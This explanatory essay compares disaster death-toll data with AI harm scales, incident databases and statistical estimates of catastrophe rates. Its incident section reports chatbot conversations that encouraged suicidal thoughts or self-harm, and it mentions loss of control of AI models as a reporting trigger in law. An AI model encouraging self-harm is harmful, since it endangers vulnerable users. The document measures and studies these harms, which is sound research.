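The total for 2025 has not yet gone through this step. At 16,607, it is far below the 2005 to 2024 average of 57,429 a year, partly because most heat deaths are still missing and because no earthquake in 2025 was as deadly as the one in Haiti in 2010. A provisional estimate puts heat deaths in European cities in the summer of 2025 at 16,469, which would nearly double the total. The 2025 figure is therefore weak evidence that the year was unusually safe.

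EM-DAT rarely records any deaths for droughts, because droughts kill people indirectly. *Earth, Wind & Fire* cites an estimate of 71,100 excess deaths in Somalia during 30 months of drought and famine between 2021 and 2024. That is magnitude 4.85 and more than four times the total for all disasters in 2025 combined. Adjusting for missing small events would not correct an omission this large, because it affects the top of the scale.

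### Are the numbers arbitrary?

*EM-DAT and quantitative analysis*, an article on the disaster research website Radix, argues that EM-DAT's thresholds of 10 deaths and 100 people affected could just as well be 11 and 99. Its example is a village of 90 people that loses nine of them to a lightning strike and copes with help from nearby. The strike kills one in ten villagers, but EM-DAT leaves it out because it falls below both thresholds. If one of the helpers lived across a border, the same disaster might count as having received international assistance and so be included.

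Radix also objects that emergency declarations and requests for aid are political acts. Some leaders avoid asking for help because it makes them look incompetent, while others ask to seem decisive. Aid from a colonial power to its colony might not have counted as international before independence, so the criterion's meaning has shifted since 1900.

De Souza adds that a government can keep a disaster out of the database by admitting to only nine deaths. This would work only if the disaster met none of the other criteria, and he doesn't give a case in which a government did it. His main example of official secrecy, the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, had an official toll of around 70,000, far above the threshold. But the threshold does give governments a stronger incentive to tell a small lie, because reporting nine deaths instead of ten can remove a disaster from the database, even though it lowers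 the magnitude by less than 0.05.

The strongest evidence that small disasters matter comes from Colombia. According to figures de Souza cites, EM-DAT recorded 97 disasters there between 1971 and 2002, while DesInventar recorded more than 19,000. The small ones caused over $1.65 billion in damage, about seven times as much as the eruption of Nevado del Ruiz, one of the country's deadliest disasters. The counts differ partly because DesInventar can enter one flood as a separate disaster in each place it affects. The comparison with Nevado del Ruiz also covers only damage in dollars, and deaths may be distributed quite differently.

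A database can keep small disasters and still separate them from large ones. The *Extensive Risk Thematic Note*, from the British development institute IIED, describes a threshold that the United Nations disaster office used. The office called disasters "intensive" if they killed at least 30 people or destroyed at least 600 houses, and "extensive" if they were smaller. Thirty deaths is as arbitrary a threshold as ten, but it sorts the records without removing any, so anyone who prefers another number can sort them again.

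EM-DAT's rule is useful because the compilers apply the same criteria to every year, so the share of small disasters it excludes should be fairly constant once reporting is complete. Van Niekerk, Noy and colleagues (2026) argue in *The World's collective disaster memory must be preserved* that transparent criteria and standard reporting make it possible to compare countries and decades. DesInventar has more detail, but it relies on voluntary contributions, and its coverage varies widely by place and period. In Peru, for example, its single source covers events near Lima much better than those in remote areas.

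*What decades of data reveal about climate disaster deaths*, from the University of Chicago, describes a study by the geophysicist B. B. Cael of nearly 2,000 of the deadliest floods, storms and temperature extremes in EM-DAT since 1988. He found that floods and storms in Asia had become rarer and less deadly, which saved about 350,000 lives by a conservative estimate. In Africa, deadly floods and storms had become more frequent, mainly because more people live in flood-prone areas. Cael used only the deadliest events, so the small events missing from EM-DAT hardly affect his results.

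A fixed minimum of ten therefore suits studies of how large disasters change over time and studies of earthquakes of almost any size, but it is a bad basis for adding up flood deaths. Despite its criticism, Radix supports continuing both databases because each has what the other lacks.

### The loss of American funding

The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) began supporting EM-DAT in 1999 and came to provide 90% of its budget. CRED's *Ongoing projects* lists the grant as running until September 2025, but in February 2025 the database's director, the epidemiologist Niko Speybroeck, received a letter saying that his team would lose the money. The Trump administration was dismantling USAID, which closed that July.

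Dunne (2026) reports in *EM-DAT*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, that the database needs only about €300,000 a year. The open letter by Van Niekerk, Noy and colleagues, published on 13 March 2026, has collected 4,776 signatures. By the end of May, Speybroeck had received "positive signals" from possible funders but nothing in writing. In June, Speybroeck, Noy, Kettner and colleagues (2026) called for a group of governments, foundations and other users to share the cost, in *The emergency events database, EM-DAT, must be preserved*. Several of these researchers work on the database and so have an interest in the outcome, but they are open about its gaps in heat deaths, indirect deaths and small disasters.

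In *2025*, a New Year message to users, Speybroeck sets out the plans for 2026. The team wants regional data centres under local management to find missing events, and better estimates of heat deaths in countries that don't register deaths reliably. Non-commercial access remains free, while companies pay for subscriptions, and a planned premium version will offer more tools. A new advisory board is to look for more varied funding, and the annual meeting of the technical advisory group is on hold.

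A shortage of money could distort the record. Delforge and colleagues single out a paid subscription to the news agency Agence France-Presse as important for finding smaller disasters. If the team had to cancel it, those disasters would be the first to disappear from the record, and the yearly count would fall even if just as many disasters occurred.

The database is still running. EM-DAT's *Introduction* (2023), which the team keeps up to date, gives the latest version of the documentation as 2026.11, dated 16 November 2026. That version brought in a new licence agreement. The database now has more than 27,000 records.

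## Where do today's scales of AI harm fall on Richardson's scale?

Current scales of AI harm cover every magnitude from a single death to extinction, but they divide that range very unevenly. On the scale that 272 experts used in a recent survey, one level runs from 100 deaths to a million, and the next from a million to the death of everyone. Laws set much lower thresholds, between one death and about 50. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, probably among the deadliest entries in the main database of AI incidents, have a combined magnitude of about 2.5.

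### Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic

In late 2025, AI experts judged how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk might do over the next five years (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). They used a five-level severity scale, with each level defined for ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and damage to democratic norms. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes the full definitions, which build on a framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

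Only the definitions of physical harm give numbers of deaths. "Negligible" means minor injuries at most, and "minor" means worse injuries but no deaths. "Substantial" means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" means mass casualties of up to a million, and "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths "or existential threat to humanity". "Casualties" often includes the wounded, but here it probably means deaths, because the "minor" level already covers severe injuries.

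### Six levels that widen as they rise

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scale with six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method from nuclear power and aerospace for estimating how likely each chain of failures is and how bad the outcome would be.

These thresholds come from the Fibonacci numbers, a sequence in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and so on. The lowest level ends at the eighth number, 21. Multiplying by the next number in the sequence gives the end of the next level:

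- 21 × 34 = 714
- 714 × 55 = 39,270
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

Rounding these numbers gives the published thresholds. Multiplying once more would put the upper end of the top level at about 117 billion deaths, 14 times the number of people alive, so in practice the world's population is the limit.

Each of these Fibonacci numbers is about 1.62 times the one before. The logarithm of 1.62 is 0.21, so each level is about 0.2 units of magnitude wider than the level below it. Wisakanto and colleagues say the widening reflects how harm from AI can cascade through society, from local incidents to threats to civilisation. That is a good reason for a scale to cover a large range, but equal steps on a logarithmic axis would do that too. The team picked the starting point to give levels of a practical size, so the thresholds are best read as conventions.

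Their examples fit the magnitudes of past events reasonably well. They put a plane crash at level 2, the 11 September attacks (magnitude 3.47) at level 3 and the Second World War (magnitude 7.22, counting battle deaths) at level 5.

### Thresholds in law and company policy

A law that requires companies to report incidents needs a threshold more than a set of grades. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The European Union's AI Act counts an incident as "serious" if an AI system directly or indirectly causes the death of one person, which is magnitude 0. It also counts serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The reporting deadline depends on the kind of harm rather than the number of deaths. It is ten days for a death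 and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, has two thresholds for deaths. If a developer loses control of a model, or someone steals its weights (the numbers it learned in training), a single death or injury makes the event a "critical safety incident". Harm from a "catastrophic risk" is also a critical safety incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the threshold for a catastrophic risk as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fifty-one deaths is magnitude 1.7, but 51 serious injuries would also meet the threshold.

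New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027. An earlier version set its threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The amended act drops that threshold and adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. Because this definition refers to catastrophic risk, California's threshold of 50 people presumably applies in New York too.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide what safeguards its models need. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the threshold is about magnitude 3.3.

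### The scales side by side

The table converts all of these into magnitudes. The top of the scale is 9.9, the magnitude of everyone now alive.

| Scale or rule | Level | Deaths | Magnitude | Width in units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Negligible and minor | none | none | – |
| | Substantial | 1 to 99 | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| | Severe | 100 to 1 million | 2 to 6 | 4 |
| | Catastrophic | over 1 million | 6 to 9.9 | 3.9 |
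| Wisakanto and colleagues | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 to 19 | 0 to 1.3 | 1.3 |
| | Tragic | 20 to 699 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 1.5 |
| | Severe | 700 to 39,999 | 2.8 to 4.6 | 1.8 |
| | Devastating | 40,000 to 3.5 million | 4.6 to 6.5 | 1.9 |
| | Extreme | 3.5 million to 500 million | 6.5 to 8.7 | 2.2 |
| | Globally catastrophic | over 500 million | 8.7 to 9.9 | 1.2 |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | 1 or more | 0 and above | – |
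| California's SB 53 | Loss of control or theft of weights | 1 or more, or an injury | 0 and above | – |
| | Catastrophic risk | over 50, counting serious injuries | 1.7 and above | – |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Critical safety incident | as in California | as in California | – |
| OpenAI (2025) | Severe harm | thousands, counting grave injuries | about 3.3 and above | – |

Both scales have levels for disasters between a single fatal accident and human extinction. An AI disaster that killed 50,000 people would be "severe" on the five-level scale and "devastating" on the six-level one. These levels matter because a disaster can be far worse than any accident so far and still leave almost everyone alive.

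The levels differ greatly in width. On the five-level scale, a plane crash that kills 150 people and a war that kills 900,000 are both "severe", although the war kills 6,000 times as many. The six-level scale puts them two levels apart. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests steps closer to Richardson's, with levels such as 0–10 deaths and 11–100 deaths in a range that extends to 10 million. Each such level except the lowest would be one unit wide. The lowest would include both an event that kills nobody and one that kills ten people. The range also leaves out the top three units of Richardson's scale.

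The same words also refer to very different amounts of harm. "Severe" harm starts at 100 deaths for the Delphi experts, 700 for Wisakanto and colleagues and thousands for OpenAI. "Catastrophic" varies even more, from a threshold of just over 50 people in California to one of 500 million for "globally catastrophic" on the six-level scale, about ten million times as many. Two people who agree that an AI system poses a catastrophic risk could therefore have in mind events seven units of magnitude apart.

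The five-level scale is least detailed at its top level, where an epidemic that killed two million people would get the same grade as human extinction, although extinction would kill about 4,000 times as many. The top level of the six-level scale is much narrower, with its highest death toll about 17 times its lowest. Neither scale has a separate level for extinction, and on Richardson's scale its magnitude is barely higher than that of an event that kills almost everyone.

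Harms without deaths get no grade on Richardson's scale, however serious they are.

### How the experts used the five levels

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It had three rounds, from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

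For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels according to how likely each level seemed. The experts did this for two futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

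| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, the chance fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, and to 7% for competition. It also stayed above 10% for environmental harm, for inequality and unemployment, and for centralisation of power, and it didn't fall below 5% for any risk.

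These percentages cover more than the chance of a million deaths. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level for any of the ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied. A financial loss of $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy would be enough. The 12.8% for false information may mostly reflect the chance of a breakdown of public trust, which needn't kill anyone. The published averages don't show how much of each figure is about deaths, so they can't be placed on Richardson's scale.

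Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the 18 risks into a single overall chance of catastrophe. They didn't ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and the risks probably depend on each other. The categories overlap too. For example, an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could fall under either dangerous capabilities or weapons.

The sample may have raised the figures. Some of the experts nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues. Earlier research has also found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher chances than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems and describe their percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies.

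Earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower chances of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But one of the main tournaments set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, or magnitude 8.9, nearly three units above the Delphi study's one million, so both sets of figures could be right. To compare them properly, the Delphi experts would have had to divide the points in their top level between smaller and larger catastrophes.

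### Are the definitions at each level equally bad?

Placing deaths, money and damage to democracy on one scale assumes that outcomes at the same level are about equally bad, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they may not be. Their example is authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that nobody can remove. The scale puts it at the same level as a million deaths (magnitude 6 on Richardson's scale), but they suggest that it might be closer to 100 million (magnitude 8).

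In a pilot, the financial threshold for catastrophic harm was $10 billion. Some existing risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more damage than that every year, so the researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. They left the threshold for deaths at a million. They also left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between two levels.

The scales differ widely in how much financial damage they treat as equivalent to one death. On the Delphi scale, "severe" starts at $100 million or 100 deaths, which is $1 million per death, while "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion or a million deaths, which is $100,000 per death. The ratio is $10 million per death for the three lowest levels of the six-level scale and $20 million for California's catastrophic risk threshold.

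These ratios affect the results, even though nobody proposed them as the price of a life. An economic disaster reaches the top level of the Delphi scale much more easily than the top level of the six-level scale, which starts at $400 trillion. Saeri and colleagues think a separate Delphi study could improve the scale by having experts first agree on which harms are equally bad. That would help, but it can't settle the disagreements that are about values.

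### Why the levels should not be averaged

The five levels are ordinal labels, like Hipparchus's classes of stars, but the mean severities above treat them as evenly spaced. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) points out that labels such as minor, moderate and severe support a ranking but no assumption about the distances between them.

Suppose experts are sure that one risk will cause severe harm, and they give another risk equal chances of causing substantial and catastrophic harm. Both risks have a mean of 4. But on a logarithmic scale, the middle of the "severe" level is 10,000 deaths, while the middle of "substantial" is about 10 deaths and the middle of "catastrophic" is about 91 million. The first risk then has an expected toll of 10,000 deaths, and the second about 46 million.

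The real results show a milder form of the same effect. Dangerous capabilities and competition both have a mean severity of 3.49, although the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%. The means of all five risks lie within 0.05 points of each other, while the chances of catastrophe range from 12.8% to 21.5%. The intervals overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain by either measure, but the means hide most of the difference in the experts' estimates. The experts gave a full set of probabilities for each risk rather than a single level, so readers can ignore the means and look at the chance of each outcome.

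Under pragmatic mitigations, the means fell by 0.36 to 0.53. A fall of 0.4 could mean that an expert moved 40 of their 100 points from minor to negligible harm, which would save no lives, or that they moved 40 points from catastrophic to severe harm.

When levels are defined in deaths, a better calculation is to convert each level into deaths and multiply by its probability. The six-level scale comes with a table in which Wisakanto and colleagues combine severity and likelihood into a risk level from 0 to 9. Parts of the table are consistent with this calculation. A 1-in-1,000 chance of 40,000 deaths, a 1-in-100,000 chance of 3.5 million and a 1-in-10-million chance of 500 million have expected tolls of 40, 35 and 50 deaths, and all three have a risk level of 6.

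Elsewhere the table does not match expected deaths. A 1-in-10 chance of 700 deaths and a 1-in-100,000 chance of 500 million deaths both get a 7, although the expected deaths are 70 and 5,000. The risk levels are therefore useful for deciding what to look at first, but adding or averaging them would repeat the mistake.

### What the incident databases hold

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two of the best-known public records of harm from AI. Neither requires any deaths, whereas EM-DAT has a threshold of ten. The AI Incident Database accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system, so a near-crash can qualify. The OECD monitor requires harm for an incident, such as an injury, damage to property or a violation of rights. It lists events that could plausibly lead to harm separately, as hazards.

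Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Much of the gap probably comes from how they collect entries. Volunteers send reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors. The OECD monitor uses language models to classify clusters of news articles. It groups articles in four-day windows, so an incident that returns to the news a month later can appear as a new one.

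Both databases rely mainly on the press. For an incident to appear, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI contributed to it, record it and report it, and the report then has to reach the database. Sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims are more likely to appear than slow harm to people in poor or remote places. A rise in the number of entries can also mean that more people use AI or that journalists pay more attention to it. The totals are therefore a poor guide to how dangerous AI has become, much as the early counts of small floods were a poor guide to flooding.

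A third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, grades incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its export of 10 June 2026 had 1,498 incidents, according to Giudici and colleagues. The largest group, with 567, involved malicious actors. The tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) that, like the Delphi scale, builds on CSET's framework. Each incident gets separate grades for direct, indirect and inferred harm for each of ten kinds of harm, which makes 30 grades per incident and 44,940 in all.

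Giudici and colleagues measured how unevenly the incidents were spread across the levels, rather than averaging these grades. They used versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. They found the most concentrated distributions for environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms, and suggest looking at these more closely when setting priorities.

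But a concentrated distribution needn't mean severe harm. According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Severity* page, only one incident has a grade above negligible for direct environmental damage, so the distribution there is probably concentrated because nearly every incident has the lowest grade. For deaths, a count of incidents in each range of magnitude would be easier to interpret.

### The deadliest incidents

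The two incidents from 2024 that Mengesha and colleagues found in a search for chatbots and self-harm were each a single suicide, which is magnitude 0. At the other end, the AI Incident Database includes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in which an automated system repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor data. The Lion Air crash of October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019 killed 157.

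| Event | Deaths | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| One suicide | 1 | 0 |
| Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 | 157 | 2.20 |
| Lion Air Flight 610 | 189 | 2.28 |
| Both crashes combined | 346 | 2.54 |

Each crash would be "severe" on the five-level scale and "tragic" on the six-level one. Whether they belong in a database of AI incidents is debatable, because the system followed fixed rules and learned nothing from data. Leaving them out would lower the highest death toll on record, but even with them included, it would take almost 2,900 times as many deaths to reach the Delphi study's catastrophic level.

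Wars could change this, because armies now use AI to help choose targets. But it is hard to tell which deaths the AI caused and which would have happened without it. Gomez and colleagues tested their rules for escalating AI incidents on ten incidents, one of which involved military targeting. The rules excluded that case because, like the existing laws they follow, they leave out military uses.

The crashes' magnitude also depends on whether they count as one event. Each belongs in Richardson's magnitude-2 band, but together they just reach magnitude 3. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem in the field whether repeated failures of one system are one incident or many. The choice makes a difference of about 0.3 units for the aircraft, but it could make a much larger one for a chatbot, which can fail in millions of separate conversations.

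Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they counted conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one case each. For 2025 they found 12 entries, but estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, at least 5,000 times as many as the year before. Nearly all of the increase in cases probably came from three entries that summarised wider patterns instead of describing one person.

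The estimate for 2025 spans about one order of magnitude, roughly the range that Richardson allowed for death tolls. Mengesha and colleagues accept wider ranges, giving up on an estimate only when the plausible range exceeds two orders of magnitude or the experts can't agree.

Whether deaths count as one incident or many also matters legally. Gomez and colleagues note that SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up related ones. If a model contributed to 60 deaths in one accident, the accident would pass the law's threshold of 50 people, but 60 suicides it contributed to in separate conversations would not, because each would be its own incident with a magnitude of 0. European rules already require banks to combine computer failures that share a root cause, and Gomez and colleagues propose the same for AI.

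## Can past death tolls tell us how likely a larger catastrophe is?

We can use past death tolls to estimate how often an event kills 1% of humanity, but the estimate for 10% is much less reliable. The likelihood of human extinction depends mostly on what happens after a disaster has killed nearly everyone, and we have no data on that. AI has not caused a series of mass-casualty events that we could extrapolate from, so the figures for AI are judgements rather than measured rates.

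### Extending the line

If the number of events falls by a constant factor with each unit of magnitude, we can estimate that factor from the many small events and use it to extrapolate the rate of events larger than any yet seen. This requires small and large events to come from the same process. As *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) explains, a power law has the same shape at every scale, which suggests that a single mechanism produces events of all sizes. On this view, a world war starts the same way as a small war but keeps growing.

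The fit for wars between states has an exponent of 1.53. If it holds for larger wars, one that kills 10% of the people now alive (830 million, or magnitude 8.9) has a chance of about 1 in 1,700 a year, or 6% a century. A war that kills everyone (8.3 billion, or magnitude 9.9) has a chance of about 1 in 5,900 a year. But the deadliest war in the data has a magnitude of 7.2, so there are no wars to check the fit against over the last 2.7 units.

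### Steinhardt's base rates

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pooled all the main causes of mass death. He wrote a script to collect Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began.

The draft *Base Rates for Catastrophe* lists 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% in less than a decade, and 11 of those happened after 1500, a rate of about two per century. Today, 1% of humanity is 83 million people, or magnitude 7.9. The table shows the six events that killed the largest shares of humanity.

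| Event | Deaths | Magnitude | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 122 million | 8.09 | 27.2% |
| Plague of Justinian, 541–549 | 39 million | 7.59 | 14.9% |
| An Lushan rebellion in China, 755–763 | 13 million | 7.11 | 4.6% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70 million | 7.85 | 3.1% |
| Influenza of 1918–1920 | 41 million | 7.61 | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic in Mexico, 1545–1548 | 9 million | 6.95 | 1.7% |

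His rate for events that kill 10% of humanity is 0.002 a year, or once in five centuries, which gives about a 5% chance over 25 years. Nothing since 1500 has killed more than 3.1%, so he extrapolated from the events above 1%. Their frequency was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share killed. An event ten times as deadly should therefore be a tenth as frequent, which is a power law with an exponent of 2.

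A direct count gives a similar answer. Two events in about 2,000 years killed more than 10%, a rate of 0.001 a year, or half of Steinhardt's. Applying the maximum-likelihood formula for wars to all 17 of his events gives an exponent of about 2.4, with a standard error of 0.3, so 2 is a little low but defensible. The 11 events since 1500 give an exponent of about 3.7 on their own, which would mean an event that kills 10% comes only once in some 20,000 years. An exponent from 11 events is very rough, but the comparison shows that the 10% rate depends almost entirely on two outbreaks of plague, both long before antibiotics.

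Steinhardt says his data very likely has reporting bias. The number of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s for every type, including famines, which better farming should have made rarer. He starts his count in 1500 for that reason, and suspects that reporting bias also explains some of the many catastrophes between 1850 and 1950. Missing events would make the true rate higher than 0.02 a year. But his list has no event above 1% since 1945. A gap that long has about a 20% chance at that rate, so it is weak evidence that the rate has fallen.

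The 1/r rule also fails for events that kill less than 1% of humanity. It predicts 0.2 events a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but the lists contain only 0.08 a year. Steinhardt suggests that either historians missed the smaller events or the true curve is log-normal. A log-normal curve would make the largest catastrophes rarer.

There is also reason to think the rule can't hold for the largest events. For events that kill 97% of humanity, it gives a rate of one every 4,900 years. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, so there should have been about 60. Steinhardt mentions one candidate, a population collapse that some researchers attribute to the Toba supervolcano. Either the frequency of events drops below the rule's rate well before the top of the scale, or the danger is much greater now than it was for scattered bands of hunters, or both.

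### Hanson's hard and soft cutoffs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed two ways to bend the curve in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, a 2007 manuscript that became a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. He separates a disaster's severity, S, from the number of people it kills, D. Severity follows a power law without an upper limit, but D can't exceed the world population, T.

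With a hard cutoff, D is simply the smaller of the two numbers:

D = min(S, T)

(The manuscript prints "max", which must be a mistake.) A disaster whose severity exceeds the population kills everyone, while a slightly weaker one leaves many people alive. Using figures for war, Hanson estimates a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction per year. That is several times the 1 in 5,900 above, mainly because he used an older exponent of 1.41. With that exponent, the earlier calculation gives 1 in 1,100.

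The soft cutoff is

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

For small disasters, the death toll, D, is almost the same as the severity, S. A disaster with a severity equal to the world population kills half of it, one nine times as severe kills 90%, and one 99 times as severe kills 99%. Each further tenfold increase in severity leaves about a tenth as many survivors. The idea is that people differ in how well they can resist a disaster, because of where they live, what they have stored or how healthy they are. Hanson gives little evidence for this pattern. He cites experiments in which bacteria and spores survived extreme shocks in similar proportions.

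He then adds a minimum number of survivors. Groups of about 70 people seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas, so he assumes humanity can recover if 100 survivors are close together. They would live as hunter-gatherers, and he estimates their descendants would need less than 20,000 years to return to today's population. If the survivors were scattered and couldn't travel, recovery might take many thousands of them.

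Under the soft cutoff, the chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is about 1 in 500,000 a year, which is 500 times lower than the chance of extinction under the hard cutoff. The choice of 100 matters far less than the choice of cutoff, since halving it to 50 lowers the rate by about 25%.

In Hanson's largest disasters, most of the deaths come from the breakdown of society afterwards. A modern economy needs electricity, water, transport and food at the same time, and losing one for long enough can bring down the rest. In his example, the collapse kills 49 of every 50 people who survive the disaster itself. He calls this part speculative, and the whole analysis "very crude and initial".

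### How Cirillo and Taleb handle the limit

The cap on deaths also matters for the average death toll of a war. Without it, a power law with an exponent below 2 gives an infinite average. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) found a way to use the power law and still get a finite average. Their data cover 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths.

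They first scale every toll to the 2015 population of 7.2 billion. The Second World War, with 73 million deaths in their data, scales to about 228 million. Each scaled toll Y then lies between a lower threshold L, here 145,000 deaths, and an upper limit H of 7.2 billion.

Next, they stretch the scale so that the upper limit moves to infinity:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The formula barely changes the value for any past war but greatly stretches the top of the range.

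| Share of humanity killed | Real toll Y | Stretched toll Z |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 million | 72.4 million |
| 10% | 720 million | 759 million |
| 50% | 3.6 billion | 5.0 billion |
| 99% | 7.13 billion | 33 billion |
| 100% | 7.2 billion | infinite |

Taleb presents the method again in his book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), where he compares the step to using log-returns in finance.

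Because Z has no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb can fit a standard curve for extreme events, the generalized Pareto distribution. Under this curve, the chance that Z exceeds the threshold by more than w is

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter σ, estimated at about 497,000, sets the scale, and ξ (xi), estimated at 1.59, determines how heavy the tail is. For large tolls, the distribution is a power law with an exponent of 1 + 1/ξ, or 1.63, so the mean of Z is infinite.

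The last step is to turn the stretched tolls back into real ones:

Y = H − (H − L) × e^((L − Z)/H)

However large Z becomes, Y stays below 7.2 billion. Averaging Y over the whole fitted curve therefore gives a finite number:

mean = L + (H − L) × e^c × c^a × Γ(1 − a, c)

where a = 1/ξ, c = σ/(ξH), and Γ(1 − a, c) is the integral of t^(−a) × e^(−t) from c to infinity.

Cirillo and Taleb call the result the shadow mean, because the data don't show it directly. They report a shadow mean of 36.9 million deaths per conflict above the threshold, about twice the plain average of 17.7 million. With other thresholds, the ratio ranges from 1.85 to 2.88. But with their published parameters, the formula gives about 30.5 million, a ratio of 1.7, so the shadow mean should be taken only as roughly double the plain average.

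The extra deaths come from hypothetical wars worse than any on the list. The worst listed conflict by share of humanity killed, the Three Kingdoms period in China, killed 19%. Under the fitted curve, about 1 in 200 conflicts above the threshold would kill a larger share, and those few conflicts account for more than 60% of the shadow mean. A plain average leaves them out, which is a good reason to distrust it. But the shadow mean depends on the curve being right above 19%, where there are no recorded conflicts to check it against.

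The estimate is fairly stable in other ways. Raising the upper limit to nine billion increases the mean by only 9%. When Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed up to a tenth of the largest conflicts 100,000 times, ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of the samples.

### One set of wars, three answers

Hanson's soft cutoff and Cirillo and Taleb's formula both convert a severity with no upper limit into a death toll that cannot exceed the population. As severity rises, the toll approaches that limit much more slowly under Hanson's cutoff. With today's population, the severity that leaves 100 survivors is 18 times the population under Cirillo and Taleb's formula and 83 million times the population under Hanson's.

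The table applies each rule to the same fit for wars between states. Cirillo and Taleb designed their formula to estimate a mean, so using it for extinction is only an illustration.

| Rule for the upper limit | Yearly chance that at least 10% die | Yearly chance that fewer than 100 survive |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 5,900 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's formula | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 27,000 |
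| Hanson's soft cutoff | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 93 million |

The three rules nearly agree at 10% but differ by a factor of more than 15,000 at the top, although they are based on the same wars. Data on more wars would make the estimate of the exponent more precise but wouldn't help to choose between the rules.

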